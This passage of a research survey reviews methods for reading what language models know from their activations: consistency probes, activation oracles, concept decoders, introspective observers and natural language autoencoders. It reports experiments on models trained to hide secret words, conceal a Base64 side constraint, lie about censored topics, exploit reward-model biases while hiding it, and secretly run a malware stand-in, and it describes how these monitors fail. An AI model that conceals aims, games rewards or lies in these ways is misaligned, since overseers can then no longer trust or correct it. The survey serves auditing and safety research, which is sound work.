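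The other datasets didn't need a planted feature. LIAR contains political statements, labeled for whether each is factually correct and whether it is left-wing. When the prompt asked about politics, every method mostly sorted the statements by politics, as it should. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes followed politics more closely than factual correctness. Results were similar for a set of online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

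The easy-to-hard probe also failed on these datasets, so training on labeled easy questions didn't prevent the failure. Accuracy on the facts in LIAR may be low partly because a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't know whether many of the political claims are true. Even so, a user would receive a list of statements sorted by politics but presented as sorted by truth.

People who look for malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. The original CCS experiments used equal numbers of true and false examples, but *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that an unequal mix can stop the method from working.

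Normalisation is a likely cause. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false. The average "Yes" activation then contains the signal for "true" as well as the signal for the word "Yes", and subtracting it removes both. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions. But they did as well as usual, or better, when trained only on incorrect ones, although the same argument predicts failure there too. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising.

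They also built a more realistic test from sequences of ten computer commands, which an AI agent had written while either doing an assigned task honestly or secretly downloading and running a harmless stand-in for malware. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. When it was 99% or 100% safe, no method trained on these sequences had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe was trained only on labeled statements comparing numbers, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but just 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

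This is the study's best result for easy labels. However, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method trained on the sequences could have learned to detect that difference in style instead of malice. This difference is less likely to explain the success of a probe trained only on numbers.

**Questions without an answer.** A good method should be confident about questions the model can answer and unsure about the rest. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. If $G$ is the set of scores for maths, $P$ the set for politics and $\mu$ an average, then

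$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2} .$$

Suppose the maths scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If every political claim scores exactly 0, relative confidence is 100%, which is ideal. If the political scores also average 0 but vary as much as the maths scores, it is 50%. If the political scores vary that much but average 4, it falls to 10%, because the method is mostly separating politics from maths.

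Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS largely separated the two subjects. Bootstrapped prompting ended up confidently classifying all the liberal claims as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp contrast between the subjects is unrealistic and misled some of the methods.

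A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is true, even on factual questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes probes trained to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. These probes failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, while probes trained on correctness labels succeeded. A model can be confident in a misconception, and it can be uncertain because a question is ambiguous.

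### Combining labels with consistency

If labels and consistency fail in different ways, a method that uses both might avoid some of the failures. EleutherAI and outside collaborators started work on such a method in 2023. VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision, chooses the direction $w$ of length 1 that maximises

$$w^{T}\big(\alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{neg}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\big)\, w .$$

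Each matrix $A$ rewards something different:

- **Variance** rewards scores that are far apart, as a form of confidence.
- **Invariance** rewards similar scores for different wordings of the same statement.
- **Negative covariance** rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation.
- **Supervision** rewards a large gap between the average labelled true statement and the average labelled false one.

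The four constants set the weight of each part. With supervision alone, the method reduces to difference-in-means, and with equal weights on variance and negative covariance, it reduces to PCA on contrast pairs. The best $w$ is the leading eigenvector of the combined matrix, which can be computed directly, whereas CCS can give different results from different random starts.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the quirky models, training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over all layers, its best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.630 for difference-in-means and 0.611 for PCA. The best settings all left out the rule about negation, which did more harm than good in this comparison. The labels helped somewhat, but no more than variance did. EleutherAI describes the experiments as largely unsuccessful.

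Canavan and colleagues tried two further ideas. Their combined probe looks for a direction that is consistent on the hard questions and correct on the easy ones, in the hope that the easy labels will rule out features such as political leaning. Their ensembles combine probes that start from many directions, since they hope at least one will track the truth. One version weights the probes by consensus, adding them one at a time and reversing any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. Another gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy labels.

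Both ideas sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political feature in LIAR but not the toxicity feature in the online comments. If most of the probes follow the professor, the ensemble probably will too. Christiano and colleagues rejected a majority vote among reporters for a similar reason.

### When a few labels are worth having

Training without labels sometimes works better than training on human labels. Wen and colleagues trained some reward models with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs and others on 512 human labels. ICM did better by 15.2% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet. When they collected 5,000 human labels, Sonnet did better with those than with ICM. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels was 66% accurate. Shrivastava and colleagues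 found something similar when they increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Accuracy rose by about 10 points with correct labels, while the label-free methods mostly stopped improving or collapsed. Large sets of labels probably teach the model something new, which a method that only draws out existing knowledge can't do.

A few labels help most when people can trust them and the unlabelled data are lopsided or full of distractions. For example, the easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 on computer commands. Labelled probes also did clearly better than label-free ones on the quirky models' hard questions. Even 20 trusted labels on the hard questions would reveal some failures. In the test with the professor, a probe that followed the professor would match only about 10 of the labels, while a good truth probe would match nearly all.

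Label-free methods make more sense when people's judgements are poor but the model has a clear concept of what they want, as when it predicts a blogger's gender from a post. It is hard to know whether the concept is clear enough. Wen and colleagues could confirm it only because they had the bloggers' real genders.

Neither approach is safe if some other feature matches the truth on every question that people can check and is more prominent than truth on the rest. The most worrying such feature is what people would believe. Trusted labels can't rule it out because people's beliefs are correct on the labelled questions, and consistency can't because people's beliefs are mostly consistent. Canavan and colleagues also didn't test models that deliberately interfere with these methods. They give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people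 wouldn't notice. Nobody would have labels for such cases, so the method could keep failing until the damage became obvious.

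## How is a language model trained to answer questions about activations?

Researchers train a language model to read activations much as they train one to read pictures. They record one model's activations in cases where they already know the answer to some question, give the activations and the question to a second language model, and train it to write the answer. Each probe is trained for one question, so a researcher with a probe for false statements needs new labels and a new probe to find out what a model assumes about its user. Anthropic hopes that reporters trained this way can serve as probes "on demand", so that a researcher only has to write down the question.

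### Answers taken from a known prompt

Most later work builds on the method in *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026), which first appeared in 2024. Earlier researchers had fed activations into a copy of the model that produced them, without training the copy further, but the results were brittle. A model's early layers normally receive codes for words, which look quite different from activations from the middle of the network. Pan and colleagues therefore trained the copy, which they call a decoder.

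Each training example starts with an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an ordinary message, such as "What color is the sky?", and a reply in character. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. For the pirate, the question might be "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". Other questions require a further step of reasoning, such as how a model with a certain goal would respond to a stressed user. The full set has 16,732 examples, based on 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 pieces of information placed in the prompt.

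In some examples the decoder receives activations from the instruction, and in others it receives only those from the message, or from the message and the reply. If it always received the instruction's activations, it could just identify the word "pirate" from that token's activations. The message's activations also contain information about the instruction, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

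The known answer in these examples is a fact about the prompt, not about the outside world (such as whether a diamond is still in a vault), and nobody has confirmed that the model represents it. The target model didn't always follow its instructions, so Pan and colleagues also had o1-preview write the sample replies. The label "like a pirate" therefore describes the instruction, even if the target model would have ignored it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they have "no ground truth for latents" and that the decoder may make things up, but argue that a decoder that only made things up would do badly on tests with known answers.

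The decoder's input is a row of dummy tokens followed by the question. As the decoder runs, the recorded activations replace its own at the dummy tokens. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights to minimise

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(\text{answer}_t \mid \text{activations, question, answer so far}) ,$$

which is small when the decoder gives each token of the known answer a high probability. Pan and colleagues tried 25 combinations of layers on Llama 3 8B. The best was to read activations from layer 15, near the middle of the target model, and insert them at the very start of the decoder, which leaves the most layers to process them.

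To test the decoder, researchers told the target model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists, none of whom appeared in the training data. The decoder received only activations from the user's messages, and GPT-4 used the decoder's answers to pick a scientist from the list. This method was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than giving GPT-4 the whole conversation, including the target model's replies. On an easier list of famous people and fictional characters, the advantage was 2.7 points. Accuracy on the scientists rose with model size, from 12% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 92% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

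Pan and colleagues also gave the decoder activations from phrases such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and asked for a related fact, such as the country's currency. Across six kinds of question, the decoder beat linear probes by an average of 32 percentage points, although the probes did better on questions about athletes' positions. This comparison overstates how well the decoder reads activations, because it only has to recognise Italy and can then supply the euro from its own memory.

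### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, asked whether more varied training would produce a reporter for general use. They trained an *activation oracle* for each of four models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. (The Claude version differs in some details from the recipe below.)

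A prompt for the oracle gives the layer that the activations came from, one question mark for each activation, and then the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The question marks are placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the activation $v_i$ from the target model is added to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert} .$$

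The double bars stand for the length of the arrow that a list of numbers represents. Suppose $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (−80, 60), which has length 100. Dividing $v$ by its length gives (−0.8, 0.6), multiplying by 5 gives (−4, 3), and adding this to $h$ gives (−1, 7). If $v$ were (−8, 6), the result would be the same. The oracle therefore receives the direction of an activation but not its size. This lets it take activations from different layers without adjustment, but any information in the size is lost.

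Pan and colleagues replaced $h$. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation instead, because replacing $h$ at this layer made the activations at the placeholders grow by a factor of 100,000 during training.

The training set has a million examples of three kinds:

| Kind | Examples | What the oracle must do | Source of the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | write the tokens just before or after the activations | the text itself |
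| Classification | 336,000 | answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a review is negative | seven existing datasets |
| System prompts | 64,000 | answer a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | the hidden instruction, as in *LatentQA* |

Context prediction needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as much training data for it as they like. Only two of the seven classification datasets, one of them by Marks and Tegmark, involve judging whether a statement is true. These two supply 96,000 examples, just under a tenth of the total. Most of the training therefore rewards the oracle for recovering the surrounding text or something that follows from it, which creates a risk of text inversion.

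Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. It took about 10 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for Qwen3 8B, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. But using an oracle takes more compute than using a probe, because the oracle has to run once for every token of its answer. Those runs take more compute than producing the activation did.

### One query from prompt to answer

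The secret-word models that Cywiński and colleagues built for the game Taboo are a good example because the researchers know the secret word. Suppose it is "gold".

1. The researcher sends the Taboo model the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The model doesn't reveal it.
2. The researcher records the activation halfway up the layers, at the token that opens the assistant's turn.
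3. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one question mark and the question "What is the secret word in this text?"
4. After the oracle's second layer, the program rescales the recorded activation and adds it at the question mark.
5. The oracle's remaining layers run as usual, and it writes an answer one token at a time. The answer is correct if it is "gold".

The word "gold" appears in neither prompt, and all of the oracle's training activations came from Gemma before Gemma was trained to play Taboo.

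### Tests on planted secrets

On the Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. That method was based on the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to a middle layer and lists the most likely words.

The choice of activations can matter as much as the choice of method. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt data scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% with a single activation from the start of the assistant's turn. Someone investigating a real model wouldn't have the answers needed to tell which option was better, and might not know there was a secret word to ask about.

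The second test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that receives two instructions at once. One is an ordinary request, and the other is a *side constraint*, such as "reply in Polish", written in Base64, a code that looks like random characters. Cywiński and colleagues trained the model on 43,000 examples to obey both instructions and never reveal the side constraint. The oracle scored 59% at recovering the side constraint, against 52% for the best earlier internal method.

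In the third test, the oracle had to report which gender a model had learned to assume for its user. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it again beat the earlier internal methods.

*Black-box* methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, are harder to beat. Cywiński and colleagues started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue, or had it write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on both the side constraint and the user's gender. The oracle matched or beat the best of them on gender and on Taboo, but did much worse on the side constraint.

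The oracle's largest lead over earlier internal methods came on Taboo, where almost every method did badly. The black-box tricks worked poorly there because training had suppressed the secret word in English, and asking for it in another language helped noticeably. Internal methods face a different problem because a model can refuse to reveal a word without using it. Many of the recorded activations may therefore not contain the word, and nobody knows how high a perfect internal method would score.

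### What did fine-tuning change?

An oracle can also describe the difference between two models. Karvonen and colleagues made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. They used ordinary chat for half of the training data to make the change harder to spot.

They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same harmless request, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other, which cancelled most of the request's effect, and asked the oracle, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An AI investigator based on GPT-5, which could also question both models, read ten of the oracle's answers and wrote a guess at what the fine-tuning had been about.

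The investigator averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 when using the oracle, meaning it had roughly identified the topic. It did equally well with an earlier method designed for this job, and slightly worse with no internal information. A higher score required detecting that something was wrong with the model, which may have been impossible in most cases because five of the six models behaved almost normally outside their topic. The oracle was more convenient, since the earlier method needed tuning for each task and the oracle had never been trained on differences between activations.

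In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with a randomly assigned favourite food, sport and so on. They then took activations from the prompt "My name is", followed by a name, and asked the oracle about that person. The answer wasn't in the prompt, so the oracle could not recover it by reconstructing the text. Accuracy was about 14% for the three open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with about 5% for untrained copies of the open models. The open models answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the models could state.

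### How much does variety help?

Karvonen and colleagues added the three kinds of training data one at a time and compared the results across 12 pairings of a model and a test. The full mixture did best in ten and was within the margin of error of the best result in the other two. Adding data also makes the training set larger, so on Qwen3 8B they compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each. The set with context prediction gave better results on most tests than the one without it, which shows that variety helps by itself. Training on the full million examples improved results further.

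The gains depend on the model. On the secret-keeping tests with Gemma and Llama, an oracle trained only on system prompts was already about as good as the best earlier internal methods. It was also more sensitive to training speed, scoring 91% on user gender at the best speed and 65% at the next best.

Researchers have since used the original recipe on questions that would be hard to settle by asking the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to test whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use, and averages over both orders of the two options in case the oracle tends to pick the last one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improvements to the recipe, including the use of activations from several layers at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that a concept can be present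 in an activation even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

### Answers that pass through a short list

An oracle gives an answer but no way to see what the answer is based on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the reporter in two. An *encoder* turns each activation into a short list of active concepts, and a *decoder* answers questions from that list, without access to the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the list to it.

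For an activation $a$, the encoder computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\big) .$$

The part in brackets gives a score to each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns what remains back into a list of numbers the decoder can take as input.

Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens and ran Llama 3.1 8B on the first 32. The encoder compressed the activations from tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16 tokens. Training kept the concepts that helped with this prediction, so nobody had to choose them in advance. A separate automated system describes each concept in words, based on the text that activates it.

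The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. They kept only conversations in which the model's answers to several questions all fitted the same assumption. These labels are closer to a belief than those in *LatentQA* because they depend on the model's behavior as well as the contents of its prompt.

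In one test, the prompt asked for a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it got the answer, the model tended to say it had used a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint far more often, but it did best when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit and gave it the full activations. Removing the limit also more than tripled the decoder's success at recognising what the model was about to do with one of three ways of disguising dangerous requests. The limit makes the decoder's answers easier to check, but it can leave out important information.

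Researchers check an answer by looking at which concepts were active. Llama 3.1 8B often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error, which is independent evidence that the decoder was right.

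The other example is weaker. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. That description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts too.

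### Models that explain their own computations

The labels can also come from experiments that test what causes the model's output. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of experiment and trained language models to predict the results in words. For example, they gave Qwen3 8B a multiple-choice question that ended with "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed.

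They trained a copy of the model under study and, for comparison, a different model of about the same size. The scores are out of 100:

| Question | How the researchers found the answer | Copy of the same model | Different model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this internal feature? | searched for the description that best predicts its activity | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
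| What happens to the output if this activation changes? | swapped in an activation from another prompt | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| What happens to the answer without this hint? | removed the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The first row is for Llama 3.1 8B, where an AI judge compared descriptions. The other two rows give the percentage of exactly correct predictions about Qwen3 8B. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half.

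Li and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access* to their own workings. In the first row, at least, the copy's advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. The closely related Llama 3 8B explained Llama 3.1 8B's features just as well as a copy did, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9. The 70B model's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations, but this was still slightly below the copy's 76.2. This is a good reason to build a reporter from a copy of the model under study.

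*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) trains the reporter inside the model itself. It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6 27B, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer sees the conversation and shares the assistant's weights and activations, so nobody has to choose which activations to pass on. Some training questions are about what the assistant will do next, with answers based on five sampled replies. Others are about a trait, such as talking like a pirate, that came from a system prompt the observer can't see.

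The researchers tested the observer on misbehaviour that its training had not covered, such as flattery, lies under pressure and cheating on coding tasks:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

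The last row suggests that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights, since larger models learned much less from the same questions and answers. Training the observer also changed the assistant. When the researchers asked the retrained assistant the same questions directly, the AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and they don't know why.

The study covers one model, includes only 40 coding cases and scores only the observer's yes-or-no judgements, not its free-form answers. It also leaves out models with planted secrets. All of the observer's training answers came from the assistant's visible behaviour, so the results don't show whether the observer can report something that the assistant represents but never reveals in its writing.

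## Are reports in words read from the activations or guessed from the text?

An activation oracle may answer a question about a model by recovering nearby text from the model's activations, which is called *text inversion*. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) gives an example in which a model has just written "modular arithmetic" and is about to stop and correct itself. A researcher gives the oracle the activations from that moment and asks what the model is unsure about, and the oracle answers "modular arithmetic". This may be the model's real doubt, but the oracle may have just recovered the phrase and offered it as a plausible answer. Activations contain information about the words just before them, and most of the oracle's training rewarded it for recovering nearby words. An answer obtained this way can be correct, but the researcher could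 have got it by reading the text.

A correct answer may also come from the oracle's own memory. Jakkli and colleagues tested oracles on Chinese models that lie about politically censored topics. The oracles started as copies of Qwen, which had already learned the censored facts, and they answered as well or better when given no activations.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems on a *LatentQA* test in which a decoder names a country's currency from the activations of a phrase. The paper compared the trained decoder with an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B that read the phrase itself. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to turn activations back into text, and gave its imperfect reconstruction of the phrase to another ordinary copy. Averaged over six kinds of question, the decoder and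 both copies got about 64% right, so the decoder did no better than a model reading the text, and the activations held enough of the text to account for its whole score. In cases set up so that the decoder had knowledge that the target model lacked, the decoder answered from its own knowledge.

### Vague and invented answers

Jakkli and colleagues tested published activation oracles on questions that a safety researcher might ask, mostly about Qwen3 32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They read activations at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning, and an AI judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers vague or generic. A typical vague answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any maths problem.

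Other answers were specific and wrong. While the model worked on arrangements of plates in a circle, the oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a problem about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by two hens. In the plates problem, the oracle seems to have detected the general type of problem and filled in the details from a more familiar one.

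Several tasks came with a baseline or a known answer:

| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the number the model is about to give | "10" or "12" for almost every problem | true answers such as −8,369 and 138 |
| Detect an answer changed to suit the user | AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 | probe: 0.77, on its own training data |
| Explain why the model is about to backtrack | right and specific about 10% of the time | about 5% without answers that the earlier text gave away |
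| Choose the reason for backtracking from four options | 66% | 47% for a model reading the same few words |

The last row is the most encouraging, but it covers only 15 questions. In the number task, the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, but the researchers didn't check.

They also tested whether the oracle follows a model's reasoning or the words around it. They took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model backtracked, then rewrote the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, keeping the words the same where the oracle read the activations. In one case, the model had originally checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the rewritten version it checked only the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the other digits. The oracle switched to the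 correct new reason in 8 of 15 cases, but in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before the place where it read the activations, so text inversion could explain them.

### Better questions and better scoring

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues blame some of these faults on the training questions. Many of the original questions asked for details of a complicated instruction. If the activations didn't contain those details, training rewarded the oracle for guessing.

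Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote better questions using a piece of the target model's own reasoning. Sonnet cut the reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part, which the oracle had to answer using activations from the first. Suppose the model counts a case twice, and the first part ends just before it corrects the mistake. The oracle can't answer a question about that mistake by repeating the nearby words. Sonnet also had to choose questions whose answers could plausibly be in the activations, but it judged this from the text, so some answers may not have been there. The oracle might also have answered some questions by guessing where the reasoning was going.

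Bauer and colleagues also made three smaller changes. The oracle received activations from five neighbouring layers, its training in token prediction used the model's own reasoning instead of web text, and each activation gave it a stronger signal. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of tests that includes models with planted secrets and is meant to limit text inversion. On a scale where guessing scores 0, the original recipe scored 0.244. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The score for giving concrete answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, although the oracle still often invented details. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial.

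They also found that some poor results came from the scoring. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle tended to answer "No" to everything, so its accuracy was 0.50. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still ranked the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues think this largely explains the near-chance result for sycophancy in the earlier tests. However, Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUROC, so the explanation works only if they calculated it from the oracle's final answers rather than its scores.

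The original oracle also scored higher with more activations. When asked to explain why Qwen3 8B was about to backtrack, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen itself scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

Repeated sampling can filter out many invented answers. On the secret-word models, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This left answers to 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of those were right. For 1,000 questions, that means about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. The filter discards most of the correct answers, which may be acceptable in an investigation where a false lead is worse than a missed answer. It can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time,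 such as a tendency to answer "10".

Bauer and colleagues also trained their oracle further on specific tasks about models' reasoning, but it consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. A researcher with a fixed question and labelled examples therefore has little reason to use an oracle. Oracles make more sense when nobody knows in advance which property to label, as with open questions such as why a model changed its answer.

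### A word that the oracle stops reporting

An oracle can also fail to report something that it has picked up from the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of Qwen3 8B to play Taboo with a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). They then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. One might expect such an oracle to become a specialist in its own model's secret, but the reverse happened:

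| The oracle's training activations came from | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3 8B | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for models trained only on the word game. With models trained to refuse questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

The information had reached the oracle, since a linear probe near its last layer identified the secret word about 93% of the time when the target model was giving hints, against 20% for guessing. The probe may have recognised which fine-tuned model the activations came from rather than the word itself, because the same models supplied its training and test data. Two other results make a real blind spot more likely. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the missing word. When a single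 model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

This may be because the secret word was present in the training activations whatever the question was, so the oracle learned to ignore it. That is a problem for auditors, who would naturally train an oracle on the model they suspect. An oracle trained on an earlier version may be safer. The failing oracles also often remained confident in a wrong word, so checking whether samples agree might not expose the problem.

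### Turning a description back into an activation

Activation oracles need questions with known answers, but researchers can rarely be certain what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* takes in an activation and writes a short description of it. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Together they form a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA.

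If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat h$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. The reconstructor learns from the error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards the descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions. The usual measure of success is

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{E\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{E\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2} ,$$

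where $\bar h$ is the average activation. This is $R^2$ again, applied to whole activations. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries of the text written by another Claude model, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. In early runs without this initial training, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

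Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly. If "true" and "false" were swapped in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructions would be identical, but a person would read the opposite of what the activation encodes. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from deliberately implausible descriptions. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but an AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

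Text inversion is a problem here too, because quoting the nearby text is a good way to describe an activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It explained 0.64 of the variance. An NLA that received activations from 12 neighbouring positions explained about 0.8, and its descriptions copied runs of 11.2 tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found some quotation in their NLAs' descriptions, which were too short to copy the full texts.

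### False claims

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during training. The false claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For example, the verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims were also more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. These checks cover only claims about the text, and nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what a model is thinking, which are the ones an auditor wants.

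Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer for true claims and penalised it for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, like the oracle answers that Jakkli and colleagues complained about. Limiting the reward to a short final phase made checkable claims substantially more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

### What NLAs have found in audits

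Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate an early version that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case where it replied in Russian, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed their suspicion, regardless of how reliable the individual descriptions were. It is hard to think of a question that would have led an activation oracle to the same discovery. Asking whether the model thinks the user is Russian already suggests an answer, while an NLA receives no such cue.

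Another test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. Its training data described a fictional study of 52 biases in the reward models that score AI replies, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI investigators with access to an NLA could discover the hidden aim without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The NLA did not noticeably increase the number of individual biases they found.

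The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so it may already have contained information about the fictional study and could have named the study from memory. However, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models, and a verbalizer that relied only on memory should have done equally well with either layer.

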